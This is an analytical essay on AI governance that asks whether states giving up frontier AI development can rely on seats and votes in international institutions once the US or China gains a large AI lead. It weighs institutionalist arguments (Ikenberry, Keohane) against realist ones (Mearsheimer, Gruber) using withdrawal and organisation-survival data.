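# Whether a voice in international institutions keeps its value when power shifts to the leading AI states

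## What is a state offered when it is offered a voice?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions in biology. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI in much the same way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the category by capability, with no threshold for size or training computation, so a system can drop out of it without changing when better ones appear.

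The leading AI states, meaning those whose governments have jurisdiction over the most capable AI, are the United States and China. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to United Nations figures reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

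Most other states depend on the leading AI states. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Washington later lifted the restriction.

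The usual reason for asking a state to stay out of advanced AI altogether is that the technology is dangerous. It could help people make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and some experts fear that humans could lose control of it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives three reasons why researchers want international limits on top of national ones: the harms cross borders, checking compliance takes cooperation because the hardware supply chain is global, and states in a race may neglect safety. Most of the proposals it reviews would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Some would let only a joint international laboratory exceed a second, higher threshold, and a few would forbid everyone from crossing a third.

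The bargain can restrict every state equally or some more than others. In the draft text of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), every party bans work towards artificial superintelligence inside its own borders, so no party gains a lead over another by signing. Other plans would have some states stop while one or a few continue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an international inspection agency and an agreement on AI chips with a US-led project, run with allies, that would carry out the frontier training. States outside such a project would want something in return for giving up a possible source of wealth and military strength that others kept. A state that agrees not to develop frontier AI in return for benefits is a *forgoing state*.

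### The things on offer

Michel Justen's post *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) lists what the US government could offer other states in exchange for commitments on who builds advanced AI and how. He sorts these offers into four overlapping groups, plus a few that fit none of them, such as promises not to do certain things.

A state might be offered money and resources, such as aid to its government or directly to its citizens, electricity grids, or perhaps a percentage of some index of AI profits. It might also get access to American models, which the US could monitor, slow down or keep one to three generations behind the best. Security benefits range from defences against biological weapons to a place under the American nuclear umbrella. The last group, "seats at the table", ranges from regular briefings and conference invitations to decision rights over whether and how to use certain advanced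 systems. It also includes places in safety research and ethics working groups, and a chance to add to the tests that American models must face.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) covers computing resources, access and money at length, then adds "Sharing Governance" as a further kind of benefit. It cites a UN count of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN system. The members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none. So there is plenty of unmet demand for seats. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

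A *seat* is a state's place in a decision-making body, including any speaking, voting or blocking rights that come with it. *Institutional voice* is a broader term for any formal right to take part in an institution's decisions.

Some researchers doubt that compensation of this sort would help weaker states. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think that, as things stand, it is more likely to reinforce American and Chinese power than to spread power more widely. Dennis and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A country builds its public services on a foreign model, and the supplier then threatens to switch the model off unless the country changes an unrelated policy. Justen worries that states expecting compensation for slowing down may first speed up so that they have more to trade.

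### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen divides his list into benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, and power-sharing, which changes it. His examples of power-sharing are the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system, which would let the recipient run it independently), offensive military technology, and a veto over key decisions to develop or deploy frontier AI. He admits that the distinction is fuzzy, since a large enough sum of money that nobody can take back also makes the recipient more powerful.

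Offering a seat counts as sharing power insofar as the seat carries significant decision-making power. A state with a decision right, unlike one that is only briefed on the leader's decisions, can change what the leader does with its most important technology, and to that extent the leader has given up some control. Justen thinks a state asked to make a real sacrifice, such as giving up its own advanced AI programme, may accept nothing less than this kind of power. In his example, Washington wants Beijing to stop developing extremely advanced AI and offers only benefits in return. China could fear that the US would later break the deal and keep the technology to itself. He adds that in a tense moment, China might even see an interest in attacking American data centres first.

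By Justen's test, a seat counts as power-sharing only if it shifts relative power, which it does only if the leader goes along with decisions it dislikes. A veto that the leader can disregard is, by the same test, closer to a briefing. So whether a forgoing state has received any power may depend on what the leader does years after the signing.

### When the usual guarantees stop working

In Justen's account, how much trust an offer requires depends on properties such as its tangibility, meaning whether the recipient can tell that it has received the thing, and its revocability, meaning whether the giver can easily take it back. Cash is tangible and hard to take back, though whether money already paid keeps its value better than a seat needs a detailed comparison. Access to a model through the provider's servers is easy to revoke. Justen doesn't assess seats on these properties, and they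 are hard to assess. A seat has a nameplate and a voting record, and a treaty may make it hard to abolish, but its holder finds out what it's worth only when a decision goes against the leading AI state.

For the near term, he lists the tools diplomats already use. A government can build a record of kept promises, accept inspections like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out at nuclear sites, let the other parties evaluate its conduct, or ratify a binding treaty. The parties can agree penalties in advance, perhaps by placing valuables in escrow that a party forfeits if it cheats. They can also move in small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart if the US broke its word.

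Most of these tools work by ensuring that a state loses something if it breaks a promise. Justen warns that they may fail in a late stage of AI development, because the leader could break nearly all its commitments "at little to no cost". His speculative examples of what could make this possible are new weapons of mass destruction, enormous wealth and autonomy, and technology that makes the leader immune to nuclear strikes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage. Here, the shorter term *decisive advantage* means a lead large enough that its holder could impose its will on all other states.

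This problem can arise even if the leader never reaches that point. Justen points out that if other states believe it could, they may refuse deals they would otherwise want, so everyone goes without the agreement. He calls the problem formidable and leaves it outside the scope of his post.

Finke reaches a similar conclusion by considering treaty design. If the signatories to an AI agreement can't switch off one another's hardware, he expects that great powers' main reason to comply will be to protect their reputations. Reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with states that lack it, but Finke is uncertain whether they will.

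### How much voice?

"A voice" can mean anything from speaking rights to a veto. The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest, each with one AI decision it could affect. The decisions are illustrations, and no existing body has all of these powers.

| Form of voice | What the holder can do | A decision it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | State its views, which nobody has to follow | Which dangers developers test a new model for |
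| One vote among many | Add one vote to a majority | The values a model's written specification tells it to follow, such as a rule against helping one government coerce another |
| Weighted vote | Cast a share of the votes that the treaty fixes | How member states divide scarce computing time |
| Blocking minority | Stop a proposal together with a few partners | A rise in the ceiling on training computation |
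| Veto | Stop a proposal alone | The release of a new model |

Most states now have a voice in the form of consultation. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026, after six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, some participants saw a first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The United States took part at working level.

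Gaining a vote is a small step up in a body with many members. In a body of 193 states that decides by simple majority, one vote decides the outcome only if the other 192 split 96 to 96. If each of them voted by coin toss, that would happen about 6% of the time. Real states vote in blocs, so the chance could be close to zero for a state outside the blocs' disputes and much higher for one that both sides are courting.

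Weighted votes can be worse than equal ones. If a leader holds 51 votes out of 100 and a simple majority decides, the other 49 cannot change the outcome, however they are divided. If a decision needs 70 votes, any group with 31 can block it. For a small state, the threshold probably matters more than its own number of votes.

Even a veto's value depends on what happens when the body fails to agree. If the leader needs the body's approval to release a model, a forgoing state can use its veto to keep the model off the market. But if the leader may release the model unless the body forbids it, the veto can only block the prohibition, and the leader can still release the model. Under either rule, a veto can't make the leader do something, such as share a medicine or protect an ally.

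### Five ways to empty a seat

A leading AI state that finds another state's vote in its way has five courses open to it.

A state can withdraw from many treaties, though some, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, require it to cite extraordinary events. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, roughly the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. He is thinking of the signatories' need to stay ahead of outsiders. Under the same clause, a state that had given up its programme years before would have four months to replace it.

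A leading state can act elsewhere. *Bypass* means reaching a result outside an institution, by acting alone, in a smaller group or through a new body, while the old seats formally remain. The US leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI and chip supply chains with 24 signatories. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, a push to shape governance outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Both show that a leading state can set up another venue quickly, but neither is clear proof of bypass, since the UN's Dialogue had made no binding decision to get around.

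It can rewrite the rules by changing the voting shares, taking a subject off the agenda or letting a mandate run out. The Global Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

A leading AI state can stay in an institution, lose a vote and ignore the decision. Dennis and colleagues note that international commitments often lack strong enforcement. They cite foreign aid, where only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded the UN's target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Even without AI, the states that fell short broke a promise to much weaker ones and faced few consequences.

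The leading state can also withhold money and information from the body. For AI the information may matter more, because delegates can't judge the release of a model they know nothing about. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Foreign delegates without such access would have to vote on the basis of whatever the leading state chose to tell them.

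### Two schools and a question

Scholars of international relations disagree about how often powerful states will take these courses. Institutionalists hold that international institutions change the behavior of states, including powerful ones, and expect entrenched seats to give weaker states some protection against later domination. Realists hold that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power among states, and they expect a dominant state to bypass a body that obstructs it.

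While a leading state still needs other states' markets, minerals, bases or goodwill, it loses something by taking any of the five courses, and a state that has forgone frontier AI has ways besides its vote to make itself heard. Once its lead has grown large, the leader may need much less from anyone, and the state without frontier AI may have little besides its seat to protect it. Does a seat lose its value when its holder needs it most?

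## Why do institutionalists expect a seat to hold against a dominant state?

Institutionalists think that a seat can keep much of its value under a dominant state, because that state has its own reasons to accept limits on its power. The best-known version of this argument is in *After Victory* (2000), where the political scientist G. John Ikenberry studied how the winners of major wars used their new position. His main cases are the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, when one state emerged from the war well ahead of the rest. A large lead in AI could put a state in a similar position without a war.

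### The bargain after a victory

Ikenberry compares victory to a windfall. The winner can dominate other states, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to turn its advantage into a lasting order that they are willing to support.

Building an international order appeals to a winner that looks ahead, because its rivals will rebuild and rules written at the height of its power may keep favouring it after its lead has shrunk. Willing compliance also takes fewer resources to sustain, since a state that rules by threats and bribes has to keep supplying both.

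As an invented example, suppose a leader can extract 10 units a year from other states while its lead lasts and 3 a year afterwards. If it shares decisions under agreed rules, it gets 6 a year throughout, or 180 over thirty years. By dominating, it gets 160 over the same period if its lead lasts ten years, and 230 if the lead lasts twenty. So this leader prefers the rules unless it expects to stay ahead for about thirteen years or more.

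The other states also have to be willing. They fear that the leader will dominate them or abandon them when they need its help. To calm both fears, the leader practises what Ikenberry calls "strategic restraint" by tying itself into alliances and organisations where other states have seats, and by accepting some limits on how it uses its power. In return, the weaker states accept its leadership and commit themselves to an order that suits it. They gain a cap on what he calls the "returns to power", so a state that loses a dispute inside the order can expect its losses to be limited and temporary.

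The last step is that leaving becomes harder every year, as ministries build departments around an organisation, armies train to its standards, and firms invest expecting its rules to last. Ikenberry calls such institutions "sticky". Earlier institutionalists, such as Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin in their reply to the realist John Mearsheimer, put more weight on how institutions provide information and discourage cheating. Ikenberry thinks the rich democracies are now so closely tied that such cheating hardly matters.

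He acknowledges that the restraint was never complete. In 1945, he writes, the United States tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free of constraint as it could.

### Would a wider gap help?

Ikenberry argues that the more unequal states are after a war, the better the prospects for a bargain between them. A leader that is far ahead can more easily give up some immediate gains in exchange for later ones. The weaker states have more to fear from it, so they are keener to get restraints in writing. He points out that the United States was in a much stronger position in 1945 than it had been in 1919, or than Britain had been in 1815, and that the 1945 settlement relied far more on institutions than the earlier two did.

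If this held for AI, a forgoing state could worry less about a growing lead. But the claim is less convincing for the leader than for the weaker states. A wide gap gives the weaker states more incentive to want restraint, but it mostly gives the leader more capacity to offer it. The leader still needs a reason to do so, and its main reason is the expectation that the gap will close. In the example above, suppose the lead still lasts ten years but domination yields 14 a year instead of 10. Domination then yields 200 over the thirty years, against 180 from the rules. A wider gap favours the bargain only if it also raises what the leader gains under the rules, or if the leader expects a steeper fall later.

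A frightened government may also want protection badly enough to accept a consultative seat where a more confident one would have held out for a veto.

Ikenberry also thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states, partly because their politics are open. Foreign governments can see a policy coming and try to influence it, and he calls these chances "voice opportunities". So America's allies got some of their protection from access to Washington as well as from their seats in institutions.

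The earlier settlements are meant to show what happens when the condition fails. In 1815 a proposed general security guarantee collapsed, and Ikenberry blames the inability of the mostly undemocratic powers to make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander of Russia conducted foreign policy so personally that nobody could rely on it. In 1919 the leading Western states were democracies, and Ikenberry believes a deal was within reach. He attributes the failure largely to Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and to poor use of American power. That explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a failure under favourable conditions can be attributed to bad luck. A forgoing state would also have to consider the risk that the next president is as stubborn as Wilson.

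### NATO without the Soviet Union

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry's best evidence is that a state at the height of its power chose to do this, and that the institutions lasted. He admits that the Cold War complicates this evidence, because fear of the Soviet Union gave the members another reason to cooperate.

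After the Soviet Union collapsed, many realists expected NATO to weaken and old rivalries to return. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry 1998) argued that they had overlooked how institutions bind their members and how the United States restrained its use of power. NATO survived and took in former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. According to a review by the historian Alex Roland, Ikenberry's book *After Victory* attributes this enlargement more to NATO's usefulness as a sticky institution than to military need.

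Ikenberry also uses the theory to explain why Moscow let a united Germany join NATO with so little resistance. He argues that Soviet leaders could see that Western institutions made it less likely that anyone would exploit Soviet weakness. The Soviet Union had no seat in NATO, so any reassurance it got came from the limits NATO members placed on one another.

Still, NATO is one alliance, and scholars picked it because it lasted. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) criticizes the large literature on NATO's persistence for hardly mentioning the alliances that dissolved once their enemy was gone. The Warsaw Pact's members voted to end it in 1991. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an American-led alliance against communism, broke up after Washington and Beijing reconciled in the 1970s. NATO's survival shows that its members wanted to keep it, but not that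 a small member's objection ever stopped the United States from doing something it badly wanted to do.

### Schweller's objection and Ikenberry's later views

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) called Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted its central idea, that a web of binding institutions effectively limits a dominant state.

There is good reason for the doubt, because a rule restrains a state only if breaking it has consequences, and other members have to impose many of them. The further ahead the leader is, the less they can do to it. If so, institutions restrain a leader least when the gap is widest, and give the least protection to the members who most want it. Institutionalists' main reply is that institutions are sticky. Leaving an organisation can be disruptive for a leader even if nobody punishes it, because the leader may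 have built its own bases, trade and procedures around it. That reply works for an old organisation that the leader uses every day, but much less well for a new one.

A Cato Institute analysis goes further, calling the picture of a single, consensual liberal order after 1945 "largely mythical". If the United States often got its way by pressure even then, it was less restrained in Ikenberry's best example than he thinks.

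Later events fit Ikenberry's theory badly. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) reconsiders the argument in light of the Iraq War, China's rise and the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order. Elsewhere, Ikenberry wrote that the orders great powers build have usually ended "in murder, not suicide". In his theory, the leading state has more to gain than anyone from keeping the order going, but now the leading state itself was attacking it.

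In a February interview with Keith Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry said the order was more likely to collapse than it had been in 2018, when he predicted it would survive. He still thinks its institutions are "very hard to kill". For example, a president cannot formally take the United States out of NATO without an act of Congress. But he concedes that a president can hollow the alliance out, and a small member's seat would then be worth much less.

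Ikenberry has also become more demanding about what makes an American promise credible. He says Congress will have to limit what a president can do by executive order if the United States is to recover its credibility, and that polarised societies find it harder to make international commitments. In *After Victory*, democracy mainly reassured the weaker states. Now those states also have to consider that an election every four years might bring in a government with no interest in the bargain. Ikenberry is no more hopeful about China, which he thinks lacks the rule of law and independent courts that international leadership requires, so neither leading AI state comfortably meets his condition.

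### How often do states leave, and how often do organisations die?

Several researchers have counted withdrawals by states and found that they are rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no upward trend. By some calculations, states carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave. About half of the states that leave come back later.

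A low rate of exit is less reassuring for a seat-holder than it sounds, because members can make large concessions to keep a powerful state from leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas regard withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tool. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, but it stayed after the other members changed the terms to lower costs for the United States.

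The same research finds that declining states are more likely to withdraw from institutions. They expect to have less bargaining power later, so they use this drastic threat while it still works. Rising states can wait and renegotiate when they are stronger. This seems to conflict with Ikenberry's argument that a leading state builds institutions because it expects to decline. Both could be right about different moments, since a state at its peak may want to lock in favourable rules and then turn against them once it feels its position slipping. If the pattern holds for AI, a leading state whose lead is growing would probably keep its membership and seek better terms later.

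International organisations cease to exist more often than their founders probably expect. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts 216 of 561 bodies created by states between 1815 and 2006 that no longer existed by 2016. She finds that the rate was much higher in periods of upheaval.

| Period | Main upheaval | Share of existing bodies that died, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | First World War and its aftermath | 35% |
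| 1929–1938 | Great Depression | 22% |
| 1939–1949 | Second World War and its aftermath | 27% |
| 1968–1978 | None worldwide | 8% |
| 1979–1988 | None worldwide | 6% |
| 1989–1998 | End of the Cold War | 18% |
| 1999–2016 | None worldwide | 6% |

The end of the Cold War is probably the best comparison for a peaceful shift of power to the leading AI states, because world wars do much more than shift power. International institutions ceased to exist at about three times the rate of the decade before.

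The averages hide large differences between organisations. Those that deal with security are more than twice as likely to cease to exist as technical ones, such as those that set standards for weights or telegraphs. Age matters too. Of the organisations less than ten years old when the Second World War began, 55% were gone by 1949, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that the danger is greatest in the first three decades. An organisation set up to govern frontier AI would be new and would deal with security and trade, so it would face both risks. It would also need time to become sticky. NATO had forty years before it lost its enemy, but a lead in AI could change a great deal in five.

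Strong formal powers do not always protect an institution from a dominant state. The European Commission for the Danube could collect tolls, borrow money and issue binding rules without asking its members, but Germany declared it dissolved in 1940. After the war Britain, France and the United States tried to revive free navigation under a reformed commission. The Soviet Union, which controlled the votes of all but one of the states along the river, rejected their proposals and led a new convention without them. The sister commission for the Rhine, which stayed under the control of the western Allies, still operates.

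Debre and Dijkstra (2020) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*. They tested what predicted the deaths of organisations in a sample of 150 between 1815 and 2014. Neither the distribution of power among an organisation's members nor their average level of democracy made a significant difference. Staff size mattered most. In their main model for the years since 1945, bodies with more than fifty permanent staff had roughly a tenth of the risk of dying that smaller ones had. Only four large bodies in the sample died, among them the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation.

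These results only partly contradict Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's, because she compares turbulent eras with calm ones, while Debre and Dijkstra measure how power is spread among each organisation's members year by year. They also think that the organisations that ended in the great shocks were mostly small. It's less clear that large secretariats help organisations survive, because states may give them to the organisations they already care about. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem but don't resolve it.

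*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. An ordinary withdrawal made no clear difference to an organisation's risk of death. When a founding member left, the risk in the following year was about five times as high, though the margin of error was very wide. When an economically powerful member left, the organisation seemed more likely to survive, but this result is weak evidence. The estimate is so extreme that there were probably no deaths at all in the year after such exits, and because only 0.7% of organisations died each year, one would expect fewer than one death after 100 exits anyway. The safer reading is that organisations can usually survive the loss of a powerful member.

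Survival is the wrong measure for a forgoing state, though, because, as Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge, it reveals little about an organisation's quality or effectiveness. The World Trade Organization (WTO) survives, but the United States has blocked the appointment of judges to its appeals body, so a government that wins a case may never get a final ruling. A forgoing state would most like to know how often a weaker member's vote changed what the strongest member did, and none of these studies records that.

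There is some indirect evidence that formal influence lasts. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, observes that it shifts slowly in international organisations because one country's gain is usually another's loss. By convention, a European still heads the IMF and an American the World Bank, long after economic weight began moving elsewhere. But these conventions benefit rich and fairly powerful states, so they are better evidence that old leaders can hold off newcomers than that weak states can hold off a leader. Frustrated newcomers can also bypass an existing organisation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in *Death of international organizations*, finds that states often prefer creating a new body to reforming an old one.

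### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has given the theory its most direct test so far. On his first day in office in January 2025, the president ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO). *Trust, Not Announcements, Will Bring America Back to the UN* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the government declared the exit complete a year later. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change has also taken effect. On 7 January 2026 the president announced plans to leave 66 more international institutions, about half of them belonging to the UN. The exit from UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, takes effect on 31 December 2026. The United States has left UNESCO twice before and rejoined both times.

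Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that the list of 66 includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the United States belongs to, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Many of the other entries are forums, funds and programmes. A few, including the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to end.

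It is more telling that Washington is staying in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. The bodies it plans to leave are mostly smaller ones where it has less influence, and they do work the administration dislikes on subjects like the environment, development and gender. An institutionalist can fairly say that the United States still values the institutions that do most for it. This should be less comforting to a forgoing state, because if its seat gave it real power to obstruct Washington on AI, that body would look more like the ones the United States is leaving than like the World Bank.

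Countries that leave international organizations do face penalties. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, report that political risk firms tend to downgrade these countries, that other states sign fewer treaties with them, and that they are less likely to win temporary seats on the Security Council. But these are averages over nearly 200 countries, and at least the last penalty doesn't apply to the United States, which has a permanent seat. The penalties were plainly not severe enough to prevent the exits.

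The organisations themselves will probably survive. By the figures above, losing a founding member like the United States is a bad sign for the WHO, but its staff of thousands makes survival more likely. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American departure may have helped the remaining members to agree on a pandemic treaty, although the treaty covers fewer countries as a result. If so, the remaining seats became more valuable for decisions among those members but less valuable for any decision that needed the United States.

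Domestic restraint has been weak so far because the president could order the exits himself. That may change in January, when, as Ryan notes, a new Congress will take control of the federal budget after the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms. Congress could restore money for UN bodies, but the president will still conduct foreign policy.

### Greenland

The dispute over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, was a harder test, because the dominant member of an alliance pressured a small one. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out military or economic force to gain control of the island. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, including Denmark, but dropped the threat within days, after announcing the framework of a deal with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. The tariff crisis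 ended without any transfer of territory.

NATO decides by consensus, so Denmark can block any NATO decision. That was of little direct use here, because Washington did not need a NATO decision to set tariffs. But Denmark had allies willing to share the threat, and it belonged to a European market that the United States wanted to trade with. Its membership of NATO and the European Union probably made that support easier to organise, and NATO's secretary general gave the president someone to make a deal with. Institutionalists can reasonably count this as evidence for their view.

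But the support worked because the United States still had something to lose in Europe. Denmark would have been in a much weaker position with the same seat but no valuable partners. Denmark had also been a loyal ally since 1949, and the alliance's durability had not prevented the threat.

### What would a decisive AI lead take away?

Ikenberry's argument needs a leader that expects to decline, needs other states' consent, and faces restraints at home.

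The leader's expectation of its own decline is the condition most likely to fail. In the earlier example, a leader that expects to stay ahead for all thirty years gets 300 from domination and 180 from the rules. If a lead in AI helped a state build the next generation of AI faster than anyone else, that state might well expect its advantage to grow. A government that is unsure when it signs how long its lead will last could offer seats in good faith, as insurance. Years later it might discover that it had never needed the insurance, and by then the other states would have given up their programmes.

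After that, only the harm it would suffer could stop the leader from breaking the bargain, and most of that harm depends on the leader needing other people. A bad reputation hurts a state that wants new treaties, and lost trade hurts one that wants foreign goods and customers. A decisive advantage, by definition, removes the need for others' consent. A smaller lead would only partly reduce that need, and a seat could keep some value for as long as the leader still wanted things it could not easily take.

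Restraint at home is the premise most likely to survive, because a lead over foreign countries doesn't by itself abolish a legislature, a court or an election. But it is a strange thing for a forgoing state to rely on, since the people doing the restraining answer to the leading state's own voters, who may not care about a foreign government's vote on AI. The American record since 2025 suggests that the details of domestic law matter a lot. The president took the United States out of the WHO by his own order, while leaving NATO would require an act of Congress. A state considering a seat would do well to find out whether the leading state's executive could leave the institution alone or would need the legislature's approval.

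## Why do realists expect dominant states to go round institutions?

Realists expect a seat in an international institution to be worth roughly as much as the power of the state that holds it. The best-known statement of this view is Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He wrote it when Western governments hoped that NATO and the European Community would keep the peace after the Cold War.

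### Mearsheimer's argument

Mearsheimer makes five assumptions. No authority stands above states. Every state has some means of attacking others. No state can be sure what the others intend, and intentions can change quickly. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it. None of these alone makes a state aggressive, but he argues that together they give each state reason to fear the rest, rely on itself and seek as much power relative to the others as it can get.

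States still cooperate in this world, but they worry that the other side will cheat or gain more than they do. The worry about cheating matters most in military affairs, because weapons can shift the balance of power fast. To see the worry about gains, suppose a deal gives one state 10 units and its partner 4. Both are better off, but the partner may refuse if it thinks the first state could turn the extra 6 into an army. A forgoing state has both worries, since the leader keeps the technology and can use it later to break the deal.

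Mearsheimer defines institutions as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete. States follow these rules by choice, because nobody can force them to. The most powerful states write the rules to keep or increase their share of world power, so institutions "largely mirror the distribution of power". He concludes that institutions have little independent effect on what states do. In his account, NATO was an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and the balance between the superpowers kept Europe stable.

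Mearsheimer's later draft, *Rise and Fall of the Liberal International Order* (2018), adds that the rules usually benefit weaker states too, but that a dominant state ignores or rewrites them when they conflict with its vital interests. So a realist can agree that a seat is useful most of the time and still expect it to fail when those interests are at stake. Mearsheimer hasn't softened his view since, and *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) describes great power competition as endemic.

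### Why would great powers invest in institutions that do not matter?

*The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) begins its reply to Mearsheimer with his forecasts. He and other realists had expected NATO to decline after the Cold War, and he had also predicted that the European Community would weaken, but by 1995 both were expanding.

Keohane and Martin asked why major governments spend money and reputation on institutions if institutions make no difference. Mearsheimer explained this by saying that American policymakers dislike realism for ideological reasons. Keohane and Martin found this hard to reconcile with a theory in which states calculate their interests rationally.

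In their own explanation, institutions not only provide information and discourage cheating but also help states settle on one deal when several are possible. They cite research on oil pollution at sea, where new rules on which tanks ships could use sharply reduced deliberate dumping. They also cite the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain's partners in the European Community imposed sanctions on Argentina, partly because the Community linked the issue to budget contributions. Outside the Community, only Commonwealth countries and the United States gave Britain significant support, and the United States waited until the fighting had started. Institutions had real effects in both cases, but neither case shows a weak state restraining a dominant one.

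In *The False Premise of Realism*, Ruggie (1995) examines what American leaders did after 1945 against realists' advice. The diplomat George Kennan urged Washington to abandon the plans for the United Nations. He also wanted any American commitment to Europe to be specific and limited in time, but President Truman chose an alliance that promised every member equal protection. Realists also belittled the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, but Ruggie notes that by 1995 there were fewer than half as many actual and potential nuclear states as experts had predicted around 1960.

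Ruggie's most dramatic case is the Suez crisis of 1956. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and President Eisenhower used the UN, along with economic pressure, to make them withdraw. Leading realists objected that he was undermining his own allies. The case shows that a dominant state can find an institution valuable, but it's weak evidence that a seat is worth having. Britain and France used their vetoes in the Security Council, and the matter then went to the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto. A realist could also have written Ruggie's description of Roosevelt's original design, in which the permanent members could use the Council but nobody could use it against them.

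The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Mearsheimer grants that NATO helped to prevent a third world war and that institutions matter "on the margins". Keohane and Martin grant that states create institutions to serve their interests, that the distribution of power shapes those institutions, and that their effects depend on both power and interests. They claim only that institutions "sometimes matter". Ruggie says that realism got a great many things right, and that America would not have promoted NATO and European unification without the Soviet threat.

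Keohane and Martin's question about investment is a serious problem for anyone who thinks institutions do nothing, but less of one for a realist who thinks they mainly serve strong states. A government may pay for an institution because it helps that government get its way, in which case the investment should not reassure the other members.

In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange with Nau and Schweller, Robert Jervis agreed with Schweller that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided that their interests require breaking the rules. But he thought institutions could matter earlier, by shaping what leaders want and which tools they have. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, and he attributed much of this to NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group, which met many of the country's needs for security and status.

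That case resembles the bargain a forgoing state would make, since West Germany did without a powerful technology and received a consultative seat, among other things. But the institution shaped the weaker party's capabilities, whereas a body for AI would have to shape the leader's, for example by affecting which systems it builds. Jervis himself thinks America's power and insularity let it resist much of this influence.

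### Moving ahead without the others

Three scholars have set out the main ways in which states can bypass institutions. Lloyd Gruber's account concerns the choice of whether to join. In *Ruling the World* (2000), he argues that members can be much worse off than before the institution existed and still have good reason to stay in it. This contradicts the common assumption that a state joins voluntarily only if it expects to be better off than before. Gruber's explanation is that strong states may have "go-it-alone power". If they can start the institution without the others, the old situation is no longer available to anyone.

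Suppose a weaker state gets 5 units of benefit a year while no institution exists. Two stronger states then set one up between themselves and draw trade and investment away from the weaker state, which leaves it with 2. It would get 3 by joining, so it joins without being threatened and ends up 2 units worse off than it was at the start.

Gruber applies this to European monetary union and to the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada and the United States had already made a trade agreement with each other before Mexico asked for one. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, he suggests that many developing countries embraced free trade more because they feared being left behind than because they expected to gain.

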